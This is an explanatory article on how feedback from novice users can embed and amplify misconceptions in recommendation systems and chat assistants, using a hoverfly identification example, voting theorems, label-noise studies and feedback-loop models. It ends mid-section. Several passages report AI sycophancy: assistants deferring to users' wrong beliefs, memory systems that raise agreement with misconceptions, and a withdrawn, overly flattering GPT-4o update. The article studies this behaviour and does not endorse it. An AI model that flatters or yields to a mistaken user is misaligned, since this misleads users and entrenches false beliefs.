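# Whether novice users' feedback becomes embedded in AI recommendation systems and amplifies their misconceptions

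## The claim and the parts of the feedback loop

Recommendation systems are programs that select or generate suggestions for a user, such as the next video in a feed, a species name for a photograph, a chat assistant's answer, or a line of code. Many of them learn from users' reactions, which can improve them a great deal but can also teach them users' mistakes. A novice user is someone who lacks the knowledge to judge reliably whether a suggestion is correct, and so may approve a wrong one. A system that treats approval as a sign of correctness may then learn the mistake and repeat it to other users. The danger is greatest when many novices share a false belief, or misconception, because they then tend to make the same error.

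Suppose a beginner photographs a hoverfly, a harmless fly with the black and yellow bands of a wasp. An identification app offers "hoverfly" first and "wasp" second. An entomologist would count the wings, since a fly has two and a wasp has four, but the beginner believes that any insect with such bands is a wasp and taps "wasp". The app's operator stores the photograph under that name as a correct answer. Other beginners do the same with their own hoverflies, and some months later the operator retrains the model on data that now include all these taps. The new model gives "wasp" a higher score for similar pictures, so the next beginner to photograph a hoverfly sees "wasp" at the top of the list and taps it.

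### Four steps

The story bundles together four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

| Step | In the hoverfly example | What would stop the loop there |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A beginner taps "wasp" | The beginner knows better, or skips the question |
| Learning | The retrained model ranks "wasp" higher | The operator does not train on taps, or experts' corrections outweigh them |
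| Adoption | A later beginner takes the insect for a wasp because the app suggested it | The later beginner looks again and disagrees |
| Repetition | The later beginner taps "wasp" too | The later beginner closes the app without tapping anything |

Adoption is hard to establish because a researcher has to know what the same people would have tapped without the system's suggestion. If the later beginner already thought that all banded insects were wasps, the suggestion changed nothing, and the second wrong tap shows only that the misconception is common.

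The reliability of an approval depends heavily on who gives it. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) examined domain experts labeling clinical text with a model's suggestions. Such labels go on to train later models, so annotators who rely too heavily on the suggestions would feed a model its own errors as if they were facts. The experts took less initiative of their own, but they did catch the model's mistakes, which beginners lack the knowledge to do.

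Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) examined a similar loop in social media feeds. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, they proposed measuring what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and then testing how each affects the next. They concluded that every one of these causal links probably exists in some form, often with small effects that depend on context. They could not conclude that the whole loop operates, because the studies of each link had used different measures and their results could not be combined. They also expected any such loop to level off eventually, if only because people have friends, other sources and limited time. The paper was about polarization and similar outcomes, but the same caution applies to misconceptions. Good evidence for each of the four steps, gathered in four different products,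 would not show that an error ever completed the loop in any one of them.

### Embedded errors and amplified errors

An error is embedded when a system has learned it and repeats it in later suggestions. It is amplified if it also becomes more frequent, or people hold it more firmly, after a pass through the feedback loop.

Suppose 30 of every 100 hoverfly photographs in the app's data are labelled "wasp". If the retrained model also labels 30 in every 100 as "wasp", the error has become embedded. If users then accept whatever the model suggests, the next batch of data will also contain 30 wrong labels per 100, and the error can persist for years without growing. The error is amplified if the suggestions also persuade beginners who would otherwise have hesitated, raising the number to, say, 40. If the wrong suggestions prompt enough experts to correct them, the number falls.

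Pagan (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorted the feedback loops in automated decision-making by type and found that they can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. According to *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), retraining a deployed model on data that its own outputs have influenced can make it both more useful and more biased. But the loop stays stable, with an upper limit on the bias, if the model stays well calibrated, meaning roughly that its answers occur in the same proportions as the labels it learned from. Models that behave as if they were sampling from their data tend to have this property. A model that always gives the most likely answer can instead amplify an error before any user has changed their mind. If 60 percent of the labels for some kind of picture are wrong in the same way, such a model will be wrong every time.

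### What counts as feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a tap on a species name, a rating, a vote, a thumbs-up or a typed correction. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a judgement, such as a click, a purchase or a suggestion left in place. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook for designers of AI products, warns that behaviour does not always show what users want, because someone may touch an item to dismiss it or out of passing curiosity. Both kinds of feedback have long shaped ordinary recommenders. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) describe a cycle in which the operator collects data from users, trains a model on the data and serves the model's suggestions back to users, whose next actions become new data. They add that implicit feedback is only a partial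 signal, and that explicit ratings are skewed because people choose what to rate and tend to choose things they like.

Chat assistants blur the line between implicit and explicit feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) marked every user message in 109 real conversations that reacted to the previous answer. They class all these reactions as implicit because nobody asked for them, though a user who types "that's wrong, it should be X" is surely giving a judgement on purpose. Reactions made up more than half of the later user messages. Complaints and rephrased requests were common, and praise was rare. In a larger sample, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused. In those cases, praise meant that users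 got what they wanted, which is different from getting a correct answer.

User feedback contains useful corrections as well as noise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, built test cases with a known right answer and had models revise their responses with and without the user's comments. The models fixed the fault significantly more often when they had the comments. Other language models, used as judges, often preferred the version that still contained the fault. A developer who discards user feedback to keep out misconceptions therefore also loses corrections that no model would have supplied.

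A single reaction seldom changes a model, because the operator first aggregates feedback, combining many users' judgements into one label, score or ranking. Under a simple majority vote, three beginners who label an insect a wasp outvote one entomologist who disagrees. Some feedback never reaches the model. Google PAIR gives the example of a "show more/less of this" button that only filters what one user sees. Anyone who claims that a particular product has a feedback loop must therefore first show that the operator trains on the reactions in question.

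### Two routes back to the user

A user's feedback can affect later recommendations through a model that all users share or through data stored about that user alone. Google PAIR's sample messages for a running app show how little of this difference is visible on screen. "Your feedback helps us improve future run recommendations" concerns every user, while "We'll improve your future run recommendations" concerns only the reader.

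One person's error can reach strangers through a shared model. The nature app iNaturalist trains its identification model on labels that its users have agreed on, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes the danger to users mistaking the assistant for an independent source. If it has learned from them, its agreement partly reflects their own opinion, and they count that opinion twice when they treat the agreement as fresh evidence. Developers make a similar mistake when they treat users' preferences as independent of the model that helped to form them.

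Personalization means adapting suggestions to one user's history, profile or stored memory without retraining the shared model. Qiu and colleagues argue that it merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. If a beginner labels a hoverfly as a wasp, the mistake then doesn't affect other users, but the app may keep calling that beginner's hoverflies wasps.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this route on chat assistants with memory, in which a separate program extracts short notes from a conversation and inserts them into later ones. They wrote conversations in which a simulated user states a plausible misconception. Using questions that a model answered correctly without this history, they counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer, a form of sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who should be corrected. On science and medicine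 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched 1.1 percent of the time when given the full earlier conversation and 2.6 to 3.7 percent of the time with one of three commercial memory systems. On moral dilemmas, the rate rose from 5.7 percent with the full conversation to between 18 and 41 percent with a memory system.

The likely cause is the note-taking, which tends to keep what the user claimed and drop what the assistant replied. With the memory system Mem0, it made almost no difference on the moral questions whether the assistant had supported or criticized the user's mistake. The user's own retraction cut the rate from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. Memory could also correct the model. When the simulated user's belief was right and the model's first answer was wrong, the stored note led the model to the right answer in 72 to 87 percent of the moral cases and about 40 percent of the scientific ones.

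When a system has memory, a user's belief can influence a later answer without being restated, which is why *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) studies the problem separately from ordinary sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement in several models but found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building profiles. These experiments cover learning by the personal route, but they do not show whether a real person would have adopted a mistake the model echoed and repeated it.

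### Why the claim needs a ground truth

A misconception requires a ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the users and the system. Film ratings have no such answer, so a user can't be mistaken about one in the way the beginner was mistaken about the hoverfly. Someone who gives a dull film five stars is reporting a taste, and a system that learns from that rating learns something true about them.

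Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) express this distinction in symbols in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. When a task has one correct answer, as in recognizing objects, each item *j* has a single true label μ<sub>j</sub>, and any departure from it is an error. When the judgement is personal, as with offensive language, person *i* has their own true label, μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, where δ<sub>ij</sub> is that person's stable difference in interpretation, so disagreement is not evidence of error. They illustrate the first case with the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. An annotator without medical knowledge marks it false, and does so again on a second attempt. Tiredness would cause occasional errors, but missing expertise causes the same error each time. A misconception is a stable error of this kind that many people share.

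In the recommender research that Chen and colleagues survey, the "ground-truth label" for a user and an item is that user's real preference, so the biases are failures to learn what people like. This research can show that feedback loops exist and amplify whatever enters them, but it cannot show that a falsehood spread. The moral dilemmas used by Bensal and colleagues are an intermediate case, because their right answers rest on strong agreement among crowd workers rather than on facts that can be checked directly. Memory did the most damage on these questions. The effect was much smaller on the scientific questions, where the word "misconception" clearly applies.

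An independent answer also matters because the loop's damage can go unnoticed without one. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. Clinicians who believe the prediction move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the hospital's records count the prediction as correct. A model retrained on such records gets worse, while its score on them holds steady or improves. The identification app has the same problem if its operator checks the model only against names that users have tapped, because every hoverfly that both the users and the model call a wasp counts as a success.

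### An's argument about experts and novices

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) gives the clearest argument for worrying about novices in particular. It starts from the premise that chat assistants defer to their users. An expert who pushes back on a draft is usually right, so deferring improves the draft, and a few rounds produce a good one. A novice who pushes back may well be wrong, but the assistant still gives way, and each round makes the work more polished and closer to what the novice already believed. In An's words, novices steer the assistant "toward increasingly confident mediocrity". The outcome therefore depends on whether the user can tell a sound answer from one that is only plausible.

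An accepts solid evidence that seems to point the other way, citing a field experiment with 5,179 customer service agents in which AI assistance raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among the least skilled. An argues that such gains occur in routine tasks with clear criteria, where the assistant can lift a beginner to a competent standard, and that the gap between experts and novices widens on tasks that call for judgement.

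The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is slight. An watched roughly 10 to 20 colleagues at one Beijing software company use AI tools in their daily work from mid-2024 on, and logged the differences informally. Tasks varied from person to person, and the quality ratings relied on judgement. An fairly calls the material "hypothesis-generating". The mechanism also operates within a single user's exchanges with an assistant, with no retraining and no other user seeing the result. Even if An is right about every colleague, the argument supports approval and the hardening of one person's belief, but does not show whether the error spreads to other users.

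Bensal and colleagues found that memory entrenches true beliefs as well as false ones, which fits An's account, although their users were simulated. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closer to directly testing the part of the claim about novices. It had real people solve problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and reports that the more sycophantic one misled novices. The experimenters told participants to always start with their own hypothesis so that the two chatbots' responses would differ, but this was not a natural way for some of them to ask. People who ask open questions give the chatbot no guess to agree with, so sycophancy has less opportunity to mislead them.

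## Why some user errors cancel out and others are learned

In the learning step of the loop, one system trains on many users' judgements. Random errors differ from user to user, so they tend to cancel when the system combines those judgements, but systematic errors lean the same way across users and survive intact or even grow. A theorem about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains much of the difference.

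### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet imagined a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and the votes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 if *p* is above one half and falls toward 0 if *p* is below one half. For an odd number of voters *n*, this chance is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup> over every *k* larger than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

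| Independent voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column describes a misconception. If each beginner has a 60 percent chance of calling a hoverfly a wasp, a majority vote among 101 beginners will give the wrong name about 98 percent of the time. An operator who asks for more votes on doubtful photographs would entrench the mistake.

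Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this reversal in real labels. Undergraduates classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, knowing what share was cancerous. People tend to miss rare things, and when only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. When the researchers took majority votes among one, three, five and seven students, the larger groups missed more. When cancerous cells were common enough that students usually caught them, larger groups missed fewer. The students shared a lean towards "healthy" rather than a false belief about cells, but a misconception would affect the vote in the same way.

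A good average score can hide this problem. If a tenth of the images show cancerous cells, someone who misses half of those and makes no other mistakes is still right 95 percent of the time.

### The effective number of voters

Users' errors can be correlated even if the users never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their votes statistically independent, because the same evidence or habits of thought may mislead them all. Similarly, beginners who learned to identify insects from the same picture book will probably misidentify the same ones.

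Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of voters. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *n* voters carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the formula to teams of AI agents and shows that the effective number levels off at 1/ρ if the correlation stays constant. At a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters count as about nine independent ones, and *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand count as about ten.

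Correlation alone only means that a majority needs more votes to become accurate. Errors persist when most people get the same cases wrong. Suppose beginners identify the insects in photographs correctly 60 percent of the time overall. Each beginner has a 75 percent chance of being right on 70 percent of the photographs, such as those of butterflies, but only a 25 percent chance on the other 30 percent, such as those of hoverflies. A majority vote among 11 beginners is then right on about 69 percent of the photographs, and a vote among 101 on about 70 percent. Fully independent voters with the same overall accuracy would reach 75 and 98 percent. Extra votes make the butterfly labels almost perfect and the hoverfly labels almost always wrong. The correlation between beginners' errors is about 0.22, so 101 beginners are equivalent to between four and five independent voters. *Odds Law* proves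 that, as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

Averaging scores also reduces random errors more than shared biases. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts the random part of their error to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel's score therefore looks precise but is almost as biased as one member's.

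In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine AI models judging how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one of the three datasets, the models were wrong on 9.1 percent of the questions where all nine agreed, compared with roughly 0.02 percent for independent judges of similar accuracy. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, a smaller but still large loss. That estimate may be generous, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a misconception that most of them shared would have counted as the right answer.

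Showing people each other's answers could further reduce the effective number of independent answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let 30 copies of a model see one another's answers to arithmetic problems, their final answers were only as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six when each copy saw only its own earlier answer. No people took part, but an app runs a similar risk if it shows users how others identified an insect before asking them to identify it.

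### What a classifier learns from wrong labels

A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, often gets only one label per item. It can still benefit from having many users, because it learns which features predict the labels across thousands of similar items. If users mistap at random, the wrong labels fall on all kinds of pictures and no feature predicts them. But if users tap "wasp" whenever they see yellow and black bands, the bands predict the label, so the model fits its training data better by learning the mistake.

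Random errors do surprisingly little harm. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The network still read more than 90 percent of new digits correctly, because the random labels largely cancelled out during training and left a weak but usable signal. More noise did require more correct labels. To reach 90 percent, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50 for each.

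The researchers then skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits. Performance stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. This resembles Condorcet's threshold, though with ten options the correct label only needs to be the most common and doesn't need a majority. The wrong labels in these experiments depended at most on which digit the image showed, never on how the digit was drawn.

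Real users' mistakes depend on the particular image, but *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that error rates can vary from item to item without changing the best classifier for two categories. For example, if users misname 45 percent of hoverflies in poor light and 5 percent in good light, "hoverfly" remains the likelier label in both conditions. A classifier can learn the mistake, however, if users get a recognizable group of images wrong more often than right.

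Such groups exist even in simple tasks. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to label tiny photographs whose correct labels were known. With ten categories and three workers per photograph, about 18 percent of individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced that to 9 percent. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong categories, the vote would have reduced it to about 6 percent. In a harder set with 100 categories, the workers' most common label was wrong for pictures of shrews, streetcars and pine trees.

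The study also used artificial labels that confused the ten categories at the same rates as the workers but ignored what was in each image. A network with standard training scored 4 to 9 percentage points lower when trained on the human labels than on the artificial ones. People had mislabeled the misleading images, and the network memorized those errors more easily. The size of the gap depended on the training method and the dataset. Some methods designed for unreliable labels nearly closed it, and it was only about one point in the 100-category set.

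In a second study, Epping and colleagues traced a systematic error from people to a model. Users of a medical labelling app classified blood cells, of which 20 percent were cancerous. Labels combined from nine users missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells, and networks trained on those labels missed 24 percent of cancerous cells in new images. The networks inherited most of the users' bias but did not amplify it. In another version, users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers corrected these using images with known diagnoses. The combined labels then missed only about 9 percent of cancerous cells, with false alarms at around 3 percent. Collecting more votes of the same kind could not have achieved this correction, because it depended on knowing the true diagnoses.

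### How a small lean becomes a uniform answer

A classifier produces probabilities, and a designer decides how to turn them into an answer. Always choosing the most likely label is most dangerous when the inputs carry little information, because a few wrong labels can then change every answer in the same way.

Suppose an app receives equal numbers of wasp and hoverfly photographs, all too blurred to tell the two insects apart. The users, who saw the live insects, name every wasp correctly but call a tenth of the hoverflies wasps, so 55 percent of the labels are "wasp" and only 5 percent of all labels are wrong. The best the model can do is give every photograph a 55 percent probability of showing a wasp. If it always picks the likeliest label, it labels every photograph "wasp" and misidentifies half of them.

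Clearer photographs weaken the effect. If a visible detail is four times as common in pictures labelled "hoverfly" as in those labelled "wasp", seeing it changes the odds of "wasp" from 55:45 to 55:180, a probability of 23 percent. The designer could also show both names with their probabilities, which would keep the bias toward "wasp" at its original size. Glickman and Sharot found the same problem in a real network trained on people's judgements of faces, where a bias of 3 percentage points grew to 15.

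### Weighting users by estimated skill

An operator can give more weight to the votes of users who know more. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that without such weights there is little reason to expect an arbitrary group of voters to satisfy the theorem, but that it can hold if the weights are sufficiently related to competence. Competent users are hard to identify, however, when nobody knows the correct answers.

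Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that estimates the answers and the users' skill together. Its usual form works in a cycle:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Estimate each user's error rates by comparing that user's labels with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to users with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers settle.

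If two options are equally likely and a user has the same accuracy *p* on both, the user's vote gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An entomologist who is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a beginner who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so it takes eight beginners to outvote the entomologist. Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app, also weights its users by estimated expertise.

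The method assumes that users' errors are independent once the true answer is given, and it needs a starting point that is mostly right. A shared misconception violates both conditions. Suppose nine beginners and one entomologist label 50 wasps and 50 hoverflies. The beginners call all 100 insects wasps, and the entomologist names every one correctly. The provisional answer is therefore "wasp" for every insect, so the beginners appear to be always right and the entomologist appears to be right only half the time. A user who appears to be right half the time gets a weight of ln(1), which is zero, so the method ignores the entomologist's labels. The mistake can't be detected from the labels alone, because they would look the same if all 100 insects were wasps and the entomologist were guessing at random.

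Kohli observed a milder failure among the nine AI judges. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent on one dataset, below the 72.0 percent of a plain majority vote, though it beat the vote by 0.8 points on another. *JABER* (2026), a more recent method for checking labels, allows that judges may agree either because a label is correct or because they share a bias, and it retains both explanations as new judgements arrive. A more direct safeguard is to mix in items with known answers and estimate skill from those, if the operator can afford to have experts prepare them.

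### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to identify a knowledgeable minority without an answer key or a record of past performance. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Their method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For instance, many people believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while those who know it is Harrisburg often know that others will say Philadelphia.

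Here is how it would work for a difficult hoverfly:

| | Share of users | Average prediction of the "wasp" vote |
|---|---|---|
| Users who answer "wasp" | 70% | 90% |
| Users who answer "hoverfly" | 30% | 78% |

The average prediction for "wasp" is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 78, or about 86 percent, but "wasp" gets only 70 percent of the votes. "Hoverfly" gets 30 percent, more than the predicted 14 percent or so, so the rule picks "hoverfly" even though most users voted for "wasp".

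Suppose 95 percent of users would call such an insect a wasp if it were one, and 70 percent would if it were a hoverfly. Users who are unsure which it is will predict that between 70 and 95 percent of people will vote "wasp". If it is a hoverfly, the actual vote for "wasp" will be 70 percent, which is below the average prediction. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that people reason sensibly from a shared understanding of how others respond, and that an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false.

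Those assumptions can fail. Suppose 5 percent of users mistakenly call a honeybee a hoverfly. If they expect 10 percent of users to agree with them, and everyone else expects only 1 percent to give that answer, the average prediction is about 1.5 percent. The actual share is higher, so "hoverfly" counts as surprisingly popular even though it is wrong. The rule also requires asking users to predict other people's answers. Most products never ask this, and a click or purchase contains no such prediction.

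### Who gives feedback, and on what

Even a perfect method of combining judgements can use only the judgements that users submit. Suppose 1,000 people see the suggestion "wasp" for a hoverfly, of whom 800 are beginners who believe it and 200 know better. If 5 percent of the beginners confirm the name and 30 percent of the others correct it, the operator receives 40 confirmations and 60 corrections. If instead 20 percent of the beginners confirm it and 5 percent of the others correct it, the operator receives 160 confirmations and 10 corrections. The majority reverses even though the users' beliefs are the same, and the operator cannot tell from the responses alone which case applies.

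Suggestions also limit the feedback users can give. If an app lists only "wasp" and "hornet", nobody can tap "hoverfly", so a lack of "hoverfly" answers is not evidence that the insect wasn't a hoverfly. Recommendation data has the same gap, because people rate items they chose from those they were shown.

Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, showed that this kind of selection can bias a system's scores even when every rating is honest. In their model, each item has a true average quality. Each user adds a private liking for some items to the system's score, picks the item with the highest total and reports how good it was. Some people pick the top-ranked item without any special liking for it, but only enthusiasts pick an item further down, so the lower item's average rating is inflated relative to the top item's.

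The effect can be large. In the simplest version, a private liking adds one point to a user's enjoyment, and each user has a 1 in 50 chance of liking each of 100 items. The top-ranked item's average rating includes only about 0.13 points of private liking, while every other item's includes a full point. If the system ranks by average ratings, an item cannot stay at the top unless it is better than its nearest rival by at least about 0.86 points. More ratings do not help, because the averages settle on the wrong values.

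Simulations with 2,000 users and 500 items gave a similar result for a more sophisticated recommender. It did best when it learned from ratings of randomly assigned items. When it learned from ratings of items that users had chosen with the help of perfect recommendations, it did barely better than no recommendations at all. A shop cannot assign purchases at random, so Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking people how an item compared with their expectations, which would in principle remove the private liking from the rating. They did not test this question on real users, and it cannot help a system that learns only from clicks.

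## Mathematical models and simulations of the loop over time

Training a model once on users' labels can embed a mistake they share. Whether the mistake grows depends on many later rounds of suggestions and retraining. Outsiders can rarely follow a real product for that long, so researchers have mostly studied the question with equations and simulated users.

### A toy model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real product. Suppose an identification app receives a steady stream of hoverfly photographs, and a share *e*<sub>0</sub> of its users believe the insect is a wasp. The app learns from the latest batch of labels. If a share *e* of those labels is wrong, the app suggests "wasp" for this share of new photographs:

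*A*(*e*) = *e*<sup>k</sup> / (*e*<sup>k</sup> + (1 − *e*)<sup>k</sup>)

The exponent *k* sets how steeply the app favours the more common label. At *k* = 1, it suggests "wasp" exactly as often as users tapped it. As *k* grows, it comes closer to giving everyone the majority's answer. Each round brings new users with the same mix of beliefs. A share *u* of them, the uptake, adopt the app's suggestion and the others keep their own view, so the share of wrong labels in the next batch is:

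*e*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *u*)*e*<sub>0</sub> + *u* · *A*(*e*)

With *k* = 3 and *u* = 0.5, if 55 percent of users start out wrong, the app suggests "wasp" for about 65 percent of the photographs, and the next batch of labels is 60 percent wrong. The next two batches are 66 and 71 percent wrong, and the error rate levels off at about 76 percent. If only 45 percent of users start out wrong, the same app brings the error rate down to about 24 percent. The loop strengthens whatever most users believe at the start, so it reduces errors when most users start out right.

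| Steepness *k* | Uptake *u* | Wrong in the long run if 55% start out wrong | Wrong in the long run if 45% start out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

Amplification occurs only if the ranking is steep and users follow it. At *k* = 1, nothing changes no matter how much people rely on the app. At 10 percent uptake, even a steep ranking adds only about one percentage point.

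Early errors can keep the error rate high even when most users are right. Suppose 45 percent of users hold the false belief, but 60 percent of the first labels are wrong because beginners were more eager to answer. With *k* = 3 and *u* = 0.5, the share of wrong labels then rises to about 67 percent instead of falling to 24 percent. This can happen only if *k* times *u* is greater than 1. Otherwise the influence of the first batch shrinks with every round, and the error rate settles at the same level regardless of the first labels.

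### Tastes that run to extremes

Errors level off in the toy model because every round brings in people whom the app has not yet influenced. Some published models instead follow one user through many rounds, and each change in that user carries over into the next round. These models represent the user's tastes, which can't be right or wrong.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represented a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is high if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. After each showing, the interest changes by an amount that depends on its current level and on chance:

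μ<sub>t+1</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + *f*(μ<sub>t</sub>, ξ<sub>t</sub>)

Here ξ<sub>t</sub> is random noise. The researchers call the interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, and they proved two theorems about an item that the system never stops showing. The weaker theorem assumes a technical condition on the noise and a threshold above which the interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. The interest will then eventually pass any limit, though it may come back. The stronger theorem also assumes that each step has a maximum size, that very high interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount, and that very low interest falls in the same way. The interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and does not come back.

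A simple user meets these conditions if their chance of clicking is 1/(1 + exp(−μ)), where μ is their interest, and each click raises μ by a small fixed amount while ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. Anyone with μ above zero clicks more than half the time, so their interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. If interest wears off as it grows, it can settle instead. In a version without noise, μ<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 + *c*)μ<sub>t</sub> + *b*, interest explodes when *c* is positive but settles at −*b*/*c* when *c* lies between −2 and 0.

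Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who saw five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five recommendation methods soon narrowed to the five items that the user's reactions reinforced most. The fifth chose items at random, and even that pushed the user's interests apart, though slowly. A system that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two systems that had to learn them from clicks.

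Real people are less consistent than this simulated user, but inconsistency alone does not stop the loop. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) added random noise to a similar user's interests. They proved that if the noise averages zero and the system eventually settles on a fixed set of items, interest in those items still grows without limit. In simulations of 2,000 steps, interests that started between −1 and 1 kept growing, though more slowly, even with noise of up to 10 in either direction.

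Occasional fresh starts limit the loop. In a second version of the model, the user loses all but a fraction *s* of an interest with probability *q* at each step. The expected interest then stays below δ(1/((1 − *s*)*q*) − 1), where δ is the average change per step, 0.005 in the simulations. If interests vanish completely once in 100 steps on average, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 percent chance of a click. If they vanish once in 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, or a 99 percent chance. A beginner who occasionally consults a field guide may get a similar fresh start, though the guide is also accurate, whereas a restart in the model draws a new interest at random.

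### Amplification through a learned ranking

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticized Jiang and colleagues' model for treating items as unrelated. A real recommender predicts that someone who liked one war film will probably like another. Their own model used matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score *s*, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). It shows each item with a probability proportional to exp(β*s*), so β controls the steepness of the ranking, as *k* does in the toy model.

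The key assumption is that users like an item with a positive score slightly more often than the system predicts, and an item with a negative score slightly less often. The gap is proportional to *s* · exp(−*s*<sup>2</sup>) / (1 + exp(|*s*|)), where *s* is the score, so it is largest for items the user feels mildly about and fades for items they already love or hate. The gap also depends on a sensitivity γ between 0 and 1, which varies by user.

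From this, Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the system's estimate of the user's preferences never settles. Unless the numbers describing the user all start at zero, they grow in overall size with every update, provided the items differ enough from one another. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign. This result is close to what the model assumes. If the user likes war films a little more than predicted, the system raises its prediction, and by assumption the user then likes them a little more than the new prediction. The proof is therefore not evidence that people behave this way.

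The researchers ran simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real ratings of films and songs. Steeper rankings concentrated suggestions faster on items that matched the user's initial tastes. The system also found rare items efficiently. Even when problematic content made up as little as 0.1 percent of the catalogue, users whose tastes leaned towards it saw more and more of it, and ordinary items with similar features led them to it. Being rare would therefore do little to keep a false claim from a user if the system had learned that the user was drawn to similar claims.

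### Simulations of choices and popularity

A feedback loop can distort a system's data even if nobody's tastes change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and its position in the list. On average, users knew 98 percent of an item's value to them in advance.

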